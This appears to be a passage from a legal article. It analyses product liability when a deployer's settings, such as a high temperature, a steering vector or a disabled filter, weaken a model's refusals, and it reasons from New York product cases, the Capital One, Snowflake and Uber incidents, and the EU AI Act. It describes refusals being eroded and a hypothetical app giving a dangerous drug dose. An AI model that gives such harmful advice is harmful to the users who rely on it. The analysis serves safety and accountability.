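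Even a perfect notice is a defense only to a claim that the developer failed to warn. The *Webb* jury rejected the claim that the asbestos was defectively designed, so the court's opinion deals only with warnings. In *Aubin*, the Florida Supreme Court likewise treated the design of Union Carbide's asbestos and the company's reliance on intermediaries as separate questions.

The injured user could therefore accept that the developer had warned the fitness company properly and still argue that the developer should have capped the temperature or built the model to keep refusing. In California and Florida, the user might not have to prove that a better design was available, because both states let a plaintiff show a design defect by proving that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. People who ask a fitness app about water pills probably don't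 expect it to give them a dangerous dose, whatever the model's developer told the fitness company.

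## Safety equipment that buyers decline or remove

The injured user may argue that the developer should have supplied the model with a filter already running. The developer may answer that it offered a filter and the fitness company declined it. New York courts have decided similar disputes about buses, loaders and meat grinders, though courts in other states need not follow those decisions. The New York courts treat a buyer that declined a safety device differently from one that removed it, so the result can depend on whether the device was optional or standard.

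### The bus alarm

On September 26, 1988, a school bus reversing in a parking yard hit Concetta Scarangella, a driver for the Huntington Coach company. Huntington had bought the bus new that year. The manufacturer, Thomas Built, offered an alarm that sounded whenever a driver shifted into reverse, but Huntington had declined it. Its president, Kevin Clifford, testified that the alarm "screams" and that neighbours of the yard were already complaining about noise. He told the drivers to use the horn instead.

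Scarangella argued that every school bus needs the alarm because a reversing driver always has a large blind spot, and offered no other evidence on the point. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), the state's highest court agreed with the trial judge that this claim should not go to a jury. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore, in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019), restated the test from that case. A product is not defective for lacking an optional safety feature if:

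1. the buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly and is actually aware that the feature is available;
2. there are normal circumstances of use in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature; and
3. the buyer is in a position to balance the benefits and risks of going without the feature in its own intended use.

Manufacturers are usually liable for design defects because they are best placed to discover them. In this case, Clifford had worked at Huntington for over 30 years and ran 190 buses, so he knew more about the yard than Thomas Built did. Besides adding to the price, the alarm made noise, and only Huntington could weigh that noise against the danger.

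The requirement about normal use is easy to meet because only some buyers need to be able to use the product normally and safely without the feature. Each buyer then decides whether it is one of them.

Showing that a buyer actually knew about a safety option takes more proof than showing that it should have known. In *Cordani v. Thompson & Johnson Equipment Company, Inc* (2005), a reversing forklift had hit a worker at a drinks distributor. The distributor's warehouse manager had read a manual that mentioned backup alarms and had asked whether the law required one, and the lease proposal had also offered them. The distributor thought an alarm would be too noisy and confusing. The appeals court dismissed the worker's claim. In another New York case about an alarm, the buyer testified that he "didn't know" it was an option, which left the manufacturer's defence in dispute. Requiring actual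 knowledge is stricter than the California rule in *Webb*, under which a supplier can sometimes rely on what its buyer *should* have known.

### The rented loader

Elias Fasolas rented a Bobcat loader for two days to clear land on his family's property. The loader had an open cab and a bucket for moving soil. A nine-foot tree, still rooted, slid past the bucket into the cab and crushed him.

Bobcat sold a kit that closed the cab with a half-inch plastic door. The kit cost about $800 to $1,000, and the machine about $22,000. Bobcat included the kit with attachments that can throw debris, such as a brush saw, but did not recommend it with the bucket, because the door would obstruct the driver's view and make it harder to get out. The rental company, Taylor, had not bought the kit.

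The jury awarded $1 million and found Fasolas blameless. It put 25% of the fault on each of two Bobcat companies, the manufacturer and a distributor, and 50% on Taylor. The trial judge had refused to let the jury consider the *Scarangella* conditions and told it to decide whether the loader was reasonably safe "to be put in the rental market". An intermediate appeals court upheld the verdict, holding that a manufacturer cannot use the exception when it sells to a rental company.

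The Court of Appeals voted six to one to order a new trial on the design claim against the Bobcat companies. DiFiore reasoned that rental was only how Fasolas got the loader, and that the use that mattered was moving soil or whatever else Taylor could expect its customers to do with it. Taylor might have been in a good position to judge those uses, since its employees testified that they asked each renter about the job and turned away unsuitable ones. Taylor also had money at stake because Fasolas's estate could sue it, and did so successfully, whereas workers' compensation law had shielded the bus company from its employees' claims.

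The court held that the evidence at the first trial did not entitle Bobcat to win outright. It left the trial judge to decide whether a new jury should consider the exception, and did not find that Bobcat had met the three conditions.

### Judge Rivera's dissent

Judge Jenny Rivera would have upheld the verdict. She wrote that Huntington controlled the yard and instructed its drivers, but Taylor had no control over a loader once a customer had taken it home. Fasolas was the person best placed to weigh the danger on his land, and no evidence showed that he knew enough to do it.

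Rivera also doubted that Taylor had known about the door. Testimony from two Taylor employees suggested they learned of it only after the accident. Bobcat's staff said that at each delivery they went through a checklist that covered the optional kit, but according to Rivera the list had 20 items and did not mention the door by name. Bobcat kept selling loaders to Taylor for years, knowing that Taylor never bought the kit. Rivera would have left Bobcat responsible and let it protect itself by contract, for instance by requiring Taylor to explain the equipment to renters.

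The fitness company is more like Taylor than Huntington because it puts its customers at risk, not its employees. *Fasolas* therefore helps the developer, since offering an app to the public does not by itself rule out the exception. Rivera's point about control is weaker for an app than for a loader, because the company runs the app while people use it and can change a setting or block an answer at any time. But her point about the person at risk is stronger, because a renter who learned about the door could have asked for one, while the app's user has no way to turn on a filter.

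### The cut gate

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks when a moulding machine severely injured his hand. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had fitted the machine with a safety gate and switches that kept it from running while the gate was open. Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window to pull the cord through. The hole also let workers reach the mould while the machine was running.

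In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), the jury put 40% of the liability on the manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, and the rest on the buyer, Plastic Jewel. The Court of Appeals dismissed the case. Chief Judge Cooke explained that a manufacturer must sell a machine that is safe at the time of sale, but is not responsible if somebody else later makes it dangerous by destroying a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

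Reed-Prentice had foreseen the change and had even written to Plastic Jewel, complaining about the holes and refusing to alter its own design. Judge Fuchsberg, dissenting in *Robinson*, pointed out that Plastic Jewel had already bought three such machines from Reed-Prentice and cut them in the same way. An expert had testified that controls needing both hands would have cost $200, and a vertical gate $400 to $500, on a machine priced at $28,000. Fuchsberg compared the sale to giving a loaded gun to a young boy. He would also have let the jury find that Reed-Prentice should have warned the workers.

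### The missing guard

The New York Court of Appeals considered such a warning claim 18 years later, in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998). Luis Liriano, also 17, had worked in a grocery's meat department for a week when a grinder took off his hand and lower forearm. His employer, Super Associated, had removed the guard that came with the machine, and no label on the machine warned against using it without one. The court held that an alteration that defeats a design claim does not always defeat a warning claim. A manufacturer cannot design a machine that nobody can alter, which is a stronger reason to excuse it from liability for the design than from giving a warning.

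The case then returned to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that had asked the question. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), the court upheld a verdict that put 5% of the liability on the manufacturer, Hobart, and 95% on Super. At a retrial limited to Liriano's own fault, the jury had found him one-third responsible. If the earlier split applies to the remaining two thirds, Hobart's total share is about 3%.

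Hobart argued that everybody knows a meat grinder is dangerous. The court answered that a warning can also inform people of a safer way to do the job. A driver who can see a steep hill gains little from a sign about the slope, but may still need a sign about a detour. Likewise, a new worker may see the danger without knowing that the grinder is supposed to have a guard. The court also made causation easier to prove. Because the lack of such a warning tends to cause this kind of accident, Hobart had to produce evidence that a warning would have made no difference.

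Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M and a lawyer in private practice, criticised both steps in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*. They noted that Liriano could not read English and that another warning label had already disappeared from the machine. Hobart had attached the guard with three rivets, and it had stayed on for more than 30 years. Given these facts, it is hard to believe that another label would have saved Liriano's hand. The objection carries less weight for software, because a developer can show the deployer's engineer a notice when the engineer changes the setting.

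### A filter that starts switched off

Suppose the developer offers a filter against dangerous advice but leaves it off by default, as Google does with the adjustable filters on its recent Gemini models. This case is closest to the bus alarm. The deployer has to put up with the filter blocking some harmless answers, which is a drawback like the alarm's noise. Many uses, such as sorting invoices, are reasonably safe without a filter, so the developer could easily meet the requirement about normal use.

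The developer would have more trouble proving that the fitness company actually knew about the filter. A line in a long technical manual might resemble Bobcat's brochure, which mentioned a "special applications kit" but, according to Rivera, did not mention the door or its purpose. The manual in *Cordani* counted as evidence of awareness because the manager testified to having read it. A developer could easily get better evidence by making every deployer choose "on" or "off" before the model answers its first request.

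The *Scarangella* court excused the manufacturer because of "a well-considered decision by the buyer", and Clifford could explain his decision. If a company never opened the settings page, the only decision about the filter was the developer's choice to leave it off by default. A court would then judge that default like any other part of the design, by weighing its risks against its usefulness and cost.

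In *Fasolas*, the majority worried that putting every safety device on every rental machine could price occasional users out of the market. This is a weaker reason to leave an AI model's filter off by default, because a deployer that doesn't want the filter can turn it off in a minute.

### When the deployer cannot measure the effect

Clifford could hear the alarm and watch the buses reverse, but the fitness company cannot tell from its app how often the model would answer a dangerous question, or how much the higher temperature and the steering vector have changed how often it would. The company may know that a filter exists without knowing that its changes have made the filter more necessary.

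The developer's defence then fails on the third condition, because a buyer that can't find out the risk can't weigh it against anything. The buyer may also lack the thorough knowledge of the product that the rule requires.

A deployer that could have tested but didn't is in a different position. The condition concerns what the buyer was able to weigh, and a company that runs its own model can measure a large drop in refusals in an afternoon. The developer could fairly argue that the company was well placed to decide, especially if the developer had told it what to test. The user would reply that a company that skipped the test did not make a well-considered decision. The New York cases do not settle this, because the bus company and the drinks distributor both understood what they were giving up.

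Rare failures are harder to find. If the configured app gives a harmful answer to one dangerous question in a thousand, the company would need to test it with about 3,000 dangerous questions suited to a coaching app to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. A small company is unlikely to write that many.

The developer can fix this part of its defence by publishing measurements. If it reports in its manual how refusals change with temperature, and how many of the requests the model no longer refuses are caught by the filter, a deployer can weigh the risks of a setting against its benefits. The *Scarangella* rule therefore gives a better defence to a developer that measures and discloses a risk than to one that avoids measuring it.

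Even without the exception, the developer would be liable only if the user showed that a model supplied with its filter off was not reasonably safe.

### A filter that the deployer switches off

Now suppose the filter was on by default, and the fitness company turned it off because it kept blocking harmless answers about fasting. Uber did something similar when it disabled Volvo's factory braking system on a test car. The developer would rely on *Robinson* and argue that the product was safe when supplied.

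The user would object that nobody altered anything. Plastic Jewel had to cut through a window, while the fitness company used a switch that the developer had provided and explained. *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), a New York Court of Appeals case about a forklift sold with a detachable overhead guard, supports this objection. The court distinguished *Robinson* and let the claim go forward because there was evidence that the manufacturer had purposely built the forklift to work without the guard. A documented off switch is strong evidence that the developer likewise built its product to work with the safeguard off.

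But a removable guard does not by itself make the manufacturer responsible. In *Darsan v. Guncalito Corp* (1989), the trial court had ruled out the alteration defence because a grinder's guard was removable, and the New York Appellate Division disagreed. A manufacturer might intend a guard to be removed only for cleaning. Similarly, a developer could argue that the switch for its safety filter was only for testing, if its manual said so. It could hardly argue this if it had approved the customer's request to turn off the filter, as Microsoft does for some customers. A deployer that lied about its product to get approval, or rewrote the software to skip the filter, would be much more like Plastic Jewel.

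So the objection is right about most switches, but it defeats only the argument that the deployer altered the product. The user must still show that the product was defective. In *Lopez*, the court decided only that there was a question for trial. Bobcat had also deliberately sold its loader without a door, and the estate's own expert conceded that the machine was not defective for every use. Once a setting counts as part of the design, the court has to ask whether the product is reasonably safe with that setting for its intended and foreseeable uses, and the developer can argue that the *Scarangella* exception applies.

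The developer has a stronger defence if it supplied the filter switched on, even though the fitness app would run without a filter either way. A company that switched the filter off must have known it existed, so the developer already has its proof of awareness. If the filter was off by default, the developer has to prove awareness some other way and can't claim that anyone altered its product. Supplying the filter switched on also protects the customers of every deployer that never looks at the settings.

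The developer might still owe a warning under *Liriano*, particularly if it can see from its records that many customers turn the filter off. The best place for the warning is beside the switch. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, it should mention the safer alternative, such as raising the threshold so that the filter blocks less but still runs. A clear warning can also protect the developer. In *Barnes v. Pine Tree Machinery* (1999), the New York Appellate Division upheld the dismissal of an injured worker's claim over a wire-stripping machine. Someone had removed the machine's guards, and it carried a label warning against operating it without them.

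### A temperature slider with no label

Because a temperature slider does not look like safety equipment, a deployer that moves it has not knowingly declined or removed any, which weakens both of the developer's defences. The *Scarangella* exception requires the buyer to know about the safety feature, and nobody has told the deployer that a low temperature helps to preserve refusals. *Robinson* requires an alteration, and choosing 1.5 on a scale that runs to 2.0 is ordinary use. Cooke wrote that a screwdriver manufacturer must expect people to pry open cans with it and must make the shank strong enough. By the same reasoning, a developer must plan for the values its own slider offers.

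The developer's best argument is that limiting the temperature slider would spoil the product. According to the New York Appellate Digest, a table saw is not defective merely because it can run without its guard, since a device that prevented this would make some cuts impossible. A temperature cap might likewise ruin a tool for inventing brand names. But a developer that runs its own model could use gated decoding to prevent most of the lost refusals and still give customers the full temperature range.

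The failure-to-warn claim is stronger here than in *Liriano*. New York requires manufacturers to warn of hidden dangers in foreseeable uses if they knew or should have known of them, and the effect of temperature on refusals is much less obvious than the danger of a meat grinder. The user might also benefit from the Second Circuit's rule on causation, which applies when the defendant's failure greatly increased the chance of the injury. That would be easier to show for Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusals weakened sharply as the temperature rose, than for Qwen2.5-7B, which had already lost many of its refusals at a temperature of 1.0.

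### A steering vector as an alteration

The steering vector is most like the hole in the gate. If the fitness company added the vector with separate software, it changed the model's internal processing in a way the developer had provided no setting for.

Unlike the company that only wanted tidy cards, Plastic Jewel could see what it had done to the gate. Cooke described a buyer "consciously bypassing built-in safety features" and making a "willful choice", which does not fit the company that wanted tidy cards. But the holding covers any later modification that substantially alters the product and causes the injury, with no mention of what the buyer knew. The developer therefore probably keeps the defence on the design claim, though a court that considered the reasons for the rule could decide otherwise.

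The user could also argue that the safeguard itself was badly designed. In *Hoover v. New Holland*, a 2014 case in New York's highest court, the owner of a post-hole digger had removed a plastic safety shield after years of use had damaged it beyond repair. The court let the design claim proceed because the shield may have been badly designed. Refusal behavior that a formatting vector can weaken is arguably badly designed too. But the user would need evidence that a more robust design was feasible, and Xiong and colleagues and Li and Kasneci made their successful repairs by changing the vectors rather than the models.

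## Customer-configured software: the Capital One breach and Uber's test car

Businesses were configuring other companies' software long before they configured language models, and some of their choices did great harm. In 2019, an intruder took data on about 98 million Americans from the bank Capital One, which kept it on Amazon's cloud. A year earlier, a Volvo that Uber had turned into a self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian while Volvo's automatic braking was off. In both incidents, the supplier's system could have been configured more safely.

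### How the intruder reached Capital One's data

Capital One rented servers and storage from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and ran a firewall to screen incoming web traffic. According to Krebs on Security (2019), Capital One had misconfigured the firewall, so the intruder could make it run commands. The method, called server-side request forgery, makes a trusted server send requests for an outsider.

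Servers on Amazon's cloud can request temporary credentials from an internal "metadata" service. The customer decides what those credentials unlock, and Capital One had given its firewall permission to list and read the bank's stored files. According to a lawsuit described in *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach*, encryption didn't protect the files because the storage automatically decrypted them for anyone with the right credentials.

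The theft therefore depended on a firewall that would forward a forged request, a metadata service that would answer it, and permissions that were too broad. Capital One controlled the firewall and the permissions, and Amazon had designed the metadata service.

Both companies told Fortune (2019) that this type of weakness "is not specific to the cloud", though some outside experts pointed to Amazon's technical setup. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They wrote that it "knew, or should have known" of the weakness, according to Nextgov's *Senators Push FTC to Investigate Amazon’s Role in Capital One Hack* (2019). Amazon replied that the forged request was only one of many steps and that the intruder could have used other methods instead, according to PubKGroup's *Senators Push for FTC Probe into Amazon over Capital One*.

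Amazon's reply is about causation, and a developer could make the same argument. If the fitness app would also have given out the dose at the default temperature, the developer's failure to cap the temperature made no difference. But the argument needs evidence. Amazon would have to show that another method would have worked against Capital One that day, not only that an intruder could have tried one.

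### The shared responsibility model

Under Amazon's shared responsibility model, the company handles security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services, while customers handle security "in" the cloud, which includes their data, firewall settings and permissions. Under this model, both of Capital One's mistakes were the bank's responsibility.

Responsibility for the metadata service is harder to assign. It was part of Amazon's system and worked as Amazon had designed it, but it became dangerous once a customer put a badly configured firewall in front of it. Similarly, a model's refusals may hold at the default settings and weaken once a deployer adds a formatting vector. Assigning "the model" to one company and "the configuration" to the other leaves it unclear who should deal with a weakness that appears only when the two are combined.

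The model is also the supplier's own account of who does what. Like the contract terms for AI services, it can settle questions of responsibility between the two companies, but the people whose data the intruder took never agreed to it.

### The penalty and the lawsuit

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. The OCC (2020) faulted the bank for moving important systems to the cloud without first setting up an effective way to assess the risks, and for not fixing the deficiencies promptly. It also faulted the design of some network security controls, according to Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined $80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020).

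The OCC penalised the bank for how it managed risk, as well as for failures in particular controls. A regulator with similar powers over the fitness company would probably care less about the temperature the company chose than about whether it had any procedure for checking refusals before launch. The penalty was based on security guidelines for banks, so it is not evidence that Amazon was blameless.

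Customers also filed more than 60 lawsuits, which a federal court in Virginia heard together. Both companies asked the judge to dismiss every claim. On September 18, 2020, the judge dismissed some and let others continue. According to Mealey's (2020), claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and breach of contract survived in part or in full against both companies. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) noted that Amazon had only an indirect relationship with the victims. That distance did not get Amazon out of the case at the first stage, as it did not for Google in *Garcia*.

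The companies then disputed whether they owed the customers any duty of care. Capital One argued that Virginia's negligence law had so far covered only physical injury, and Amazon joined its request for the judge to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court’s Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020). The judge refused but later agreed to put the question to the Supreme Court of Virginia, which declined to answer it. A user whose only loss was money spent on bad financial advice from a chatbot might face the same obstacle, but the fitness app's user, who ended up in hospital, would not.

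The plaintiffs said Amazon had taken on a duty because it should have secured its networks and known of the threats to Capital One's data, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021). In July 2021, Amazon asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. The judge heard a full day of argument that September but had not ruled when the parties agreed to settle in December.

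In 2022, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia approved a $190 million settlement fund (*Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*). That is less than $2 for each person affected, before lawyers' fees, although anyone with out-of-pocket losses could claim up to $25,000. Capital One also promised to change its security practices. A judge who approves a settlement decides whether the deal is fair and does not rule on the underlying claims, so nobody knows how a jury would have divided the fault between the bank and Amazon.

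A supplier's position is worse when the alleged flaw is in its own product. Accellion sold a file-transfer program that allegedly had security holes, and in October 2024 a federal court in California let consumers' negligence claim against it go forward, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024). An AI developer would be in a position rather like Accellion's if its model stopped refusing harmful requests at temperatures the developer permits, and more like Amazon's if a customer had built an unusual vector.

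### Amazon's later default as evidence

In November 2019, less than four months after Capital One announced the breach, Amazon released a second version of the metadata service. The new version requires a program to first obtain a token, using a kind of request that an attacker usually cannot make a firewall send. Amazon left the old version running, and customers who wanted the protection had to switch it off. In 2024, Amazon began to make the new version the only one active by default, starting with newly released types of server.

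The slow pace has an innocent explanation. Many customers had software written for the old version, and a sudden change would have broken it. Anthropic handled the temperature setting similarly, making new Claude models reject it while older models continued to accept it. Starting with new products avoids breaking existing customers' software but leaves those customers exposed to the old risk.

An injured person would want to show a jury such a change as proof that the supplier could have acted sooner. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs in federal court from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, because companies might otherwise put off repairs to avoid creating evidence against themselves. The judge may admit the measure for another purpose, such as proving that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that.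 So a developer that added gated decoding after an accident could keep the change from the jury by conceding that it had been feasible before the accident. If the developer insisted that nobody could have kept refusals stable at high temperatures, the plaintiff could introduce the change as evidence.

Amazon could make the attack harder for all its customers with one engineering change, while each customer could protect only itself. This suggests that a rule holding only the configuring company liable would have left Amazon free to skip a useful precaution. Capital One is still responsible, since it could easily have narrowed its firewall's permissions.

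### Snowflake and the missing second factor

Between April and June 2024, thieves stole data belonging to customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data in the cloud. They logged in with passwords that malware had captured earlier. According to BTW Media's *Snowflake's credential theft campaign and the limits of shared responsibility*, the accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. The accounts also had no list restricting which networks could connect. The investigation found no evidence that the thieves had got in through a breach of Snowflake's own systems.

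Reports differ on how many organisations lost data. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) puts the number at 165 or more. According to BTW Media, about 165 organisations received notices of possible exposure, but this does not confirm that all of them lost data. The plaintiffs allege that the thieves took the personal information of more than 500 million people.

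Snowflake offered the second factor but did not automatically require it, as the plaintiffs complained in the *Gianne v Neiman Marcus complaint* (2024). Each client controlled whether its own users enrolled, according to BTW Media. The second factor was optional, like the filter, but it has few of the drawbacks of a bus alarm. It takes users a few seconds, and it is hard to think of a company holding millions of customer records that would be reasonably safe without it.

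The plaintiffs also allege that Snowflake is jointly responsible with its clients for protecting the data because it works under a "shared responsibility" model, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation* page. Cloud companies use that phrase to explain what customers must do, but plaintiffs can use it to argue that the supplier had duties too. An AI developer that tells deployers "safety is a shared responsibility" can expect the same argument.

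BTW Media points out that, besides controlling the default, Snowflake ran the login page that accepted the stolen passwords and could see patterns across customers that no single customer could see. A developer that hosts its own model has the same kinds of control. If several deployers' apps begin answering drug questions after similar changes, only the developer can notice the pattern.

Like Amazon, Snowflake began with new customers. In late 2024, it made the second factor the default for people who log in to newly created accounts, and it announced that it would phase out password-only logins by people in existing accounts.

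### Where the Snowflake cases stand

Judge Brian Morris, who is handling the federal cases together in Montana, refused in October 2025 to dismiss consumer claims against Snowflake and several of its clients, according to MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025). He also let parents and students from Los Angeles schools pursue negligence claims, as Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reported.

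Several of the clients have paid settlements. The car-parts chain Advance Auto Parts agreed to a $10 million fund, which Morris provisionally approved in the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Amended Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval*. A Texas judge gave final approval to AT&T's $177 million settlement, according to Law360's *AT&T Users' Attys Score $59M, $177M Data Breach Deal OK'd*, though that sum also covers an earlier breach unrelated to Snowflake.

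In December 2025, the Advance Auto plaintiffs and Snowflake asked Morris to dismiss the plaintiffs' claims against the company for good, which he did in the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025). He granted a similar motion for the Neiman Marcus plaintiffs the same day. Those two groups of cases, at least, ended without settling what the supplier owed.

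The rest of the cases continue. In August 2026, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation was still sending new ones to Montana for joint pretrial proceedings (*Transfer Order*, 2026).

Two side disputes matter for deployers. Morris ordered Ticketmaster to hand over material on its investigation after the theft and on its security spending, according to Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*. A fitness company that reran the user's question after the accident could likewise have to show the plaintiff its results. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* reports that the lender LendingTree failed to move its customers' claims into private arbitration because an appeals court held that the design of its websites had prevented real agreement to the terms. An app maker's terms of use may also fail to keep it out of court.

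### Uber's test car and Volvo's brakes

Uber fitted its own experimental driving system to Volvo XC90s, which came from the factory with a system that could warn of a collision and brake automatically, including for pedestrians. Volvo's system worked when a person drove but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo had enabled Uber to build the car that way.

Both companies gave technical reasons, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

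On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The system in Uber's test car detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and each time it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect them.

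The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then waited one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It still did not brake hard after that, because Uber had programmed it not to use emergency braking only to make a crash less severe. The operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, was streaming a television show on a phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

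Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed the sensors worked perfectly. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course, a standard XC90 either missed the crash dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

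### What the safety board concluded

The NTSB found that Uber's decision to disable Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities" had removed a layer of safety and increased the risk. The qualification matters because the board accepted that Uber was responding to a real technical problem, and wrote that the effect of removing one layer depends on what the remaining layers can do. Uber's own braking was weaker in some respects than the braking it replaced. Uber had also removed a second observer a few months earlier, when it cut the crew from two operators to one.

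A deployer can justify switching off a developer's filter that clashes with its own if its own filter catches as much. It should compare the two on the same dangerous questions before launch, with its other changes in place, since a higher temperature leaves more for the filter to catch.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Volvo does not appear in the board's statement of cause, even though it had made the deactivation possible.

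This is good evidence about how the crash happened but not about who should pay. The board does not assign liability, and federal law bars anyone from using its report in a lawsuit for damages.

Uber's tests resumed in December 2018 with Volvo's warning and braking systems left on. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority. The two companies therefore needed at most nine months to resolve the conflict that had justified turning the systems off, and Uber was also rebuilding much of its safety programme during that time. Volvo helped Uber restore a safeguard that Uber had removed but, unlike Amazon and Snowflake, did not need to change what it sold to everybody.

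### The settlement and the criminal case

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, announced that she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors did charge the operator with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

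The operator, the only person convicted, had not chosen to disable the brakes, delay the emergency response or send out one operator instead of two. The operator's conduct was still inexcusable, and the board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But the board also cited research showing that people are very bad at watching an automated system for rare failures, and that they get worse as the system improves. For the same reason, human review is a weak substitute for a filter. If a fitness company hired a coach to skim every card, the coach might well miss the one with the dose after thousands of harmless ones.

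### Why the configuring company bore most of the consequences

Capital One paid the OCC's penalty, Snowflake's clients have paid the large settlements, and the safety board criticized Uber, not Volvo. These outcomes are consistent with a rule that whoever configures a system is responsible for it, but they have other explanations. The OCC was enforcing standards for banks. Capital One's customers had an alleged contract with the bank and none with Amazon, and Uber employed the operator. People also tend to sue the company whose name they know.

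No court in these cases decided what share of the loss the supplier should bear. If the fitness company's user sued both the company and the developer, the developer could point to who had paid in the past but would have no precedent to cite.

### A firewall rule can be read, but a vector must be measured

In the Capital One and Snowflake thefts, a criminal exploited the bad configuration, so the companies had someone else to blame. The fitness app's user asked a plain question and got a wrong answer, so neither company in that case could blame an intruder for the injury unless the user had worked hard to trick the model.

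A more serious difference is how a customer finds out that a setting is wrong. An engineer at Capital One could have found the problem without staging an attack, by comparing the files the firewall was allowed to read with the files it needed. The second login factor is even easier to check, because it is either on or off and everybody knows that on is safer.

A steering vector is a list of numbers, and an engineer can't tell from reading them how it will affect a model's refusals. Li and colleagues found that the name of the trait a vector targets is also a poor guide. The engineer has to test the configured model with dangerous questions, which gives only an estimate of the effect.

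A deployer that chooses a bad vector is therefore harder to blame than a bank that grants needless permissions. The deployer may have made no mistake that a careful colleague could have spotted. If it is at fault, it is for not measuring the vector's effects, much as the OCC faulted Capital One's risk assessment. That criticism is fair only if the deployer had some reason to assess the setting, and in the fitness case the developer was the company most likely to give it one.

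The danger at Capital One also came from a combination of parts, so the contrast with firewalls can be overstated. Someone who reviewed only the firewall's traffic rules might not have thought about the metadata service behind it. Uber's case is closer to an AI model's, because nobody could tell from the wiring diagram how many crashes Volvo's brakes would prevent. Volvo had to run simulations to find out. It ran them after Herzberg's death, but it didn't need to wait for a crash.

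Temperature is an intermediate case between the firewall and the vector. Its effect on refusals has to be measured, as the vector's does, but the developer can measure it once on behalf of all deployers. A deployer could then check its temperature setting against a published table, much as an engineer checks a firewall rule, and would have little excuse for getting it wrong.

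## European Union rules on deployers, modifiers and component makers

The European Union handles safety duties and compensation in separate laws. The AI Act sets out what companies must do when they make or use AI systems, and regulators enforce it. The Product Liability Directive, which the EU rewrote in 2024, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products. A company that complies with the Act can therefore still owe damages, and a breach doesn't necessarily mean that it owes any.

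### Which systems the AI Act's main duties cover

The Act's rules on instructions, deployers and modifications apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

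Fitness coaching is not on the list. An app marketed for managing medication might be a medical device, which could make it high-risk by the first route, but an ordinary coaching app probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

Under the Act, a business that builds an app around someone else's model can be the "provider" of the app, while the developer remains the provider of the model. The fitness company is probably the provider of its app.

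Hiring is on the list, so a hiring tool is a better example of how the rules work. Suppose a developer sells a retailer a finished tool that ranks job applicants and answers managers' questions about them. The developer has trained it to refuse to guess an applicant's age or health. The retailer runs the tool on its own servers and can change the temperature setting.

### Instructions and the duty to follow them

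Under Article 13 of the Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the developer must give the retailer instructions for use. These must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the tool's accuracy or robustness, as well as circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

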